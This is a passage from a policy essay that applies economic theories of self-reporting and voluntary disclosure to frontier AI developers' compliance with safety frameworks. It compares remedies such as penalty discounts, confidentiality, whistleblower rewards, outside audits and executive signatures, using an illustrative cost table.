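*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that companies will tend to suppress records of dangers to avoid accountability unless the law requires documentation and someone scrutinises it. A developer can also avoid learning about the dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including putting little effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities and not running the relevant tests. A duty to inquire into compliance would uncover a skipped test if the developer had promised that test in its framework, but it would do little about a weak test that technically met the promise.

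### What the theory of self-reporting recommends

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) set out the standard economic approach to self-reporting, which is to charge offenders who report themselves about what they would have expected to pay if they had kept quiet. If a violation carries a $1 million fine and the regulator catches 10% of offenders, an offender who keeps quiet will pay $100,000 on average, so the regulator should charge one who reports slightly less than that.

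Breaking the law is then no more attractive than before, because the expected fine is almost the same. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to find violators who report themselves, and they pay a known fine instead of risking a much larger one.

Under the rule, discounts must be large when detection is rare. EPA's 75% reduction in its gravity-based penalty is enough to make disclosure worthwhile only if a company thinks it has at least a 25% chance of getting caught, leaving aside its other costs and any separate penalty for lying. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught needs a 90% reduction.

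Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, was less optimistic. He found that a regulator that uses self-reports can audit companies less often but must punish them more often, because companies that admit violations also pay penalties. Self-reporting may not be worthwhile, then, if penalties are expensive to impose. This objection seems weak for frontier AI, where there are few developers and an audit probably costs more than collecting a fine from a company that has admitted its breach.

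Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, added cleanup to the benefits of self-reporting. Without self-reporting, only offenders that the regulator catches have to clean up the harm, but if a reward leads all offenders to report, all of them clean it up. This may be the best argument for rewarding disclosure of a skipped safety test, because the developer can still run the test, and customers are using an untested model until it does.

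But a discount can reduce only the costs that the government controls. In the worked example, even if the government waived the entire fine for the skipped test, disclosing would cost the developer $2.5 million in repairs, publicity and lawsuits, compared with $850,000 for lying. Kaplow and Shavell's discount works best when the fine is most of what an offender fears. A frontier developer may worry more about losing customers, or about a damaging story shortly before it sells shares to the public.

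### When silence reveals bad news

Economists have argued that companies will disclose voluntarily. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a company with good news has a reason to prove it, so the public should suspect a company that stays silent.

If five developers kept 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of their safety commitments and none disclosed its record, customers would assume that each kept the average, 80%. The best developer would gain by proving its record. The average for the other four would then fall to 75%, so the second-best would gain by proving its own, and so on. Eventually only the worst developer would have nothing to gain by disclosing, and everyone could infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process "unraveling".

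The theory of voluntary disclosure probably won't work well for compliance with safety frameworks. It assumes that a company can withhold evidence but can't fake it, yet the worst developer could sign the same certificate as the best. The best developer could publish its test results instead, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that it had published all of them.

Another assumption is that everyone knows the silent company has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that if investors can't tell whether a manager knows anything, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who knows nothing. Similarly, outsiders can't distinguish a developer that never searched for missing tests from one that found five and didn't report them. This gives regulators another reason to require an inquiry. If every developer has to look, none can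 plausibly claim to have no information to report.

Disclosure also has costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which only the company knows what disclosure will cost it, so outsiders can't be sure whether a silent company has bad news or just a high disclosure cost. For a developer, that cost might come from exposing a trade secret or affecting a pending lawsuit. The paper also finds that uncertainty about these costs can lead companies to disclose unfavourable news systematically, so it can encourage either silence or disclosure. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that even a tiny amount of noise can greatly change the standard model's predictions, and in one case produces full disclosure. The theory is too sensitive to its assumptions for a legislature to rely on it.

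Finally, unraveling requires the audience to draw the right conclusion from silence. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, ran an experiment in which people could delegate decisions to AI systems from a pool of ten, some of them low quality. Participants who had no information about quality used the systems too little when few were bad and too much when many were bad, and they learned only slightly over ten rounds. When participants could see each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the bad ones.

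The researchers, not competing suppliers, decided what participants could see, so the study did not directly test unraveling. It still suggests that ordinary customers are poor at allowing for what they can't see. Regulators and large business customers may be more suspicious.

A regulator learns more from a missing filing when filing is mandatory. If nine of ten large developers submitted a compliance statement, the regulator would know to contact the tenth first. The example therefore gives a developer that files nothing a 30% chance of discovery, three times the chance after a false certificate.

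### How far each remedy moves the numbers

Researchers do not appear to have modelled this three-way choice for frontier developers, but several recent papers propose remedies that would affect it. The table applies each remedy to the skipped evaluation. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Remedy | Assumed change | Disclose | Certify falsely | File nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $3.00 million | $0.85 million | $3.25 million |
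| Penalty discount | No fine for a breach the developer discloses | $2.50 million | $0.85 million | $3.25 million |
| Confidentiality | Publicity and lawsuits after disclosure cost $0.5 million instead of $2 million | $1.50 million | $0.85 million | $3.25 million |
| Higher penalty for not filing | $10 million instead of $1 million | $3.00 million | $0.85 million | $12.25 million |
| Whistleblower rewards | Chance of discovery rises to 25% after a false certificate and 40% after not filing | $3.00 million | $2.13 million | $4.00 million |
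| Outside audits | Chance of discovery rises to 50% in both cases | $3.00 million | $4.25 million | $4.75 million |
| Discount, confidentiality and whistleblower rewards together | All three changes | $1.00 million | $2.13 million | $4.00 million |

Personal signatures are missing because they mainly change the officer's costs, not the company's.

### Penalty discounts

A discount on the fine for developers that disclose noncompliance has little effect here because the fine is already small. It would matter more if the legislature raised the fine for breaking a framework, because the discount would stop the higher fine from discouraging disclosure.

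*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53, gives some support for rewards. It notes evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors or other incentives. People who report vaccine reactions are often busy doctors with nothing to hide, so some of the underreporting may come from inconvenience more than fear.

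If the discount for disclosing is too generous, it weakens deterrence. New York's DFS refused a safe harbor partly because companies might file acknowledgments as insurance, and the environmental studies found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations. Kaplow and Shavell's rule limits the loss of deterrence by keeping the fine at about what an offender would have expected to pay without disclosing. But a regulator would struggle to apply the rule precisely because nobody knows what share of skipped tests goes undetected.

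### Confidentiality

In the example, confidentiality encourages disclosure more than a discount does because publicity and lawsuits cause the largest losses from disclosing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. They would probably be more willing to share those results with a regulator than with the public.

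*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes a compromise called tiered disclosure, which participants supported: general findings are shared widely, and detailed scenarios go only to trusted technical bodies. Participants also warned that without liability protection, people may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. Compliance filings could be tiered too, with the regulator receiving the name of the model and the missing test, and the public learning only how many material failures each developer reported.

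Keeping disclosures secret deprives customers, investors and outside researchers of information they could use to put pressure on the developer. If the regulator is understaffed or too friendly with the industry, nobody else can notice that it has failed to act. It would help if the state published each disclosure after the repair or after a year, whichever came first. This would protect an open weakness without hiding it forever. But developers would want to avoid the later publicity, so a delay would encourage disclosure less than permanent secrecy would.

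Confidentiality has the effect shown in the table only if it also covers lawsuits. An exemption from public-records requests does not by itself stop a customer who sues the developer from demanding a copy of the filing.

### Higher penalties for not filing

A $10 million fine for not filing makes silence by far the worst choice, but it doesn't change whether a noncompliant developer does better by disclosing or by falsely certifying compliance. A developer that would have stayed silent now has to choose between a disclosure that harms it and a lie that carries little risk. The regulator might see filing rates rise to 100% and learn less than before, because it can no longer use missing filings to decide where to look.

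The penalty still has to be high enough that developers don't treat it as a fee. In the example, silence would cost more than disclosure only if the penalty exceeded $750,000, which is roughly twice New York's registration penalty for a full year. A high penalty also gives developers more reason to restructure so that the law doesn't cover them, as some small listed companies did under Sarbanes-Oxley. This remedy should therefore come with better detection of false certificates and a definition of "developer" that is hard to escape.

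### Whistleblower rewards

The employee who found the missing result can expose a false certificate far more easily than an inspector can. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that programmes work better if they have enough staff and money, pay and protect whistleblowers, let them report anonymously and advise them beforehand. The cases cover people who came forward, so they are better evidence about what whistleblowers need than about how many others kept quiet.

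A whistleblower reward set as a percentage of the fine would be small under SB 53. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, and an engineer at a leading laboratory may own stock worth many times that. A fixed reward or a larger fine would be more persuasive. Protection from retaliation may matter more than either to someone who wants to keep working in the field.

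Rewards can also make companies more secretive, because managers who fear informants may tell fewer people about test results. Rewards may also lead an employee to go straight to the state when telling a manager would have fixed the problem that day. A programme can make this less likely by paying employees who report internally first, as long as they go to the state within a set period.

### Outside audits

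Audits change the example most because they make discovery likely enough that disclosing noncompliance costs less than certifying or not filing. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that independent reviews can increase compliance with a framework and reassure people inside and outside the company. They describe "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" versions, which differ in who does the review, how the reviewers assess compliance and what they disclose.

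The 50% chance of discovery assumes a competent auditor who wants to find problems. The Gujarat trial showed that this assumption can fail badly when companies choose and pay their auditors. If the auditor were so lenient that the chance stayed at 10%, the developer would pay for the audit and still find lying cheapest. It would also have a clean report to show if anyone later questioned its certificate.

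The auditor also needs the developer's records. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows that if regulators can judge a model only by its outputs, a provider may be able to combine two noncompliant models into a mixture that passes.

Audits take money and staff time. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of AI providers and the businesses that use their models, finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption. This concern is reasonable in general but is a weak objection to auditing only the largest developers. For them, complacency is a more serious side effect, since officers may stop looking for failures themselves if they expect the auditor to find them.

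### Personal signatures

In the model so far, the developer is a single decision-maker, but a chief executive does not personally receive the $2.15 million the company saves by lying. If a false certificate could cost her $10 million in lost pay, fines and legal fees, a 10% chance of discovery means an expected personal loss of $1 million. She would need a large bonus or strong loyalty to the company to accept that. Requiring her to sign the certificate can therefore prevent a lie that would benefit shareholders, provided the company doesn't cover her losses.

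Having to sign a certification may make an executive look harder for noncompliance, but only under a standard that punishes carelessness. If she is liable only for certifications she knows are false, fear of liability gives her even more reason to avoid the details. Executives who must inquire often ask subordinates to sign statements of their own, which can turn up problems or just spread the blame.

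Personal liability can also give an executive a reason to keep lying. Suppose a chief executive falsely certified compliance last year and discovers a related failure this year. Disclosing it would lead the regulator to last year's certificate, so she has a personal reason to certify falsely again, even if the company would gain by admitting both failures. Angelucci and Han, in a study of corporate crime, note that schemes that reward companies for reporting often also shield the employees involved from individual sanctions, whereas schemes for employees who report are rare. A law that required signatures could reduce the personal penalty for an officer who corrected a false certificate before anyone else exposed it. It should withhold that reduction from an officer who had planned the lie. Otherwise, executives could certify falsely and correct the certificate only if an investigation seemed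 likely.
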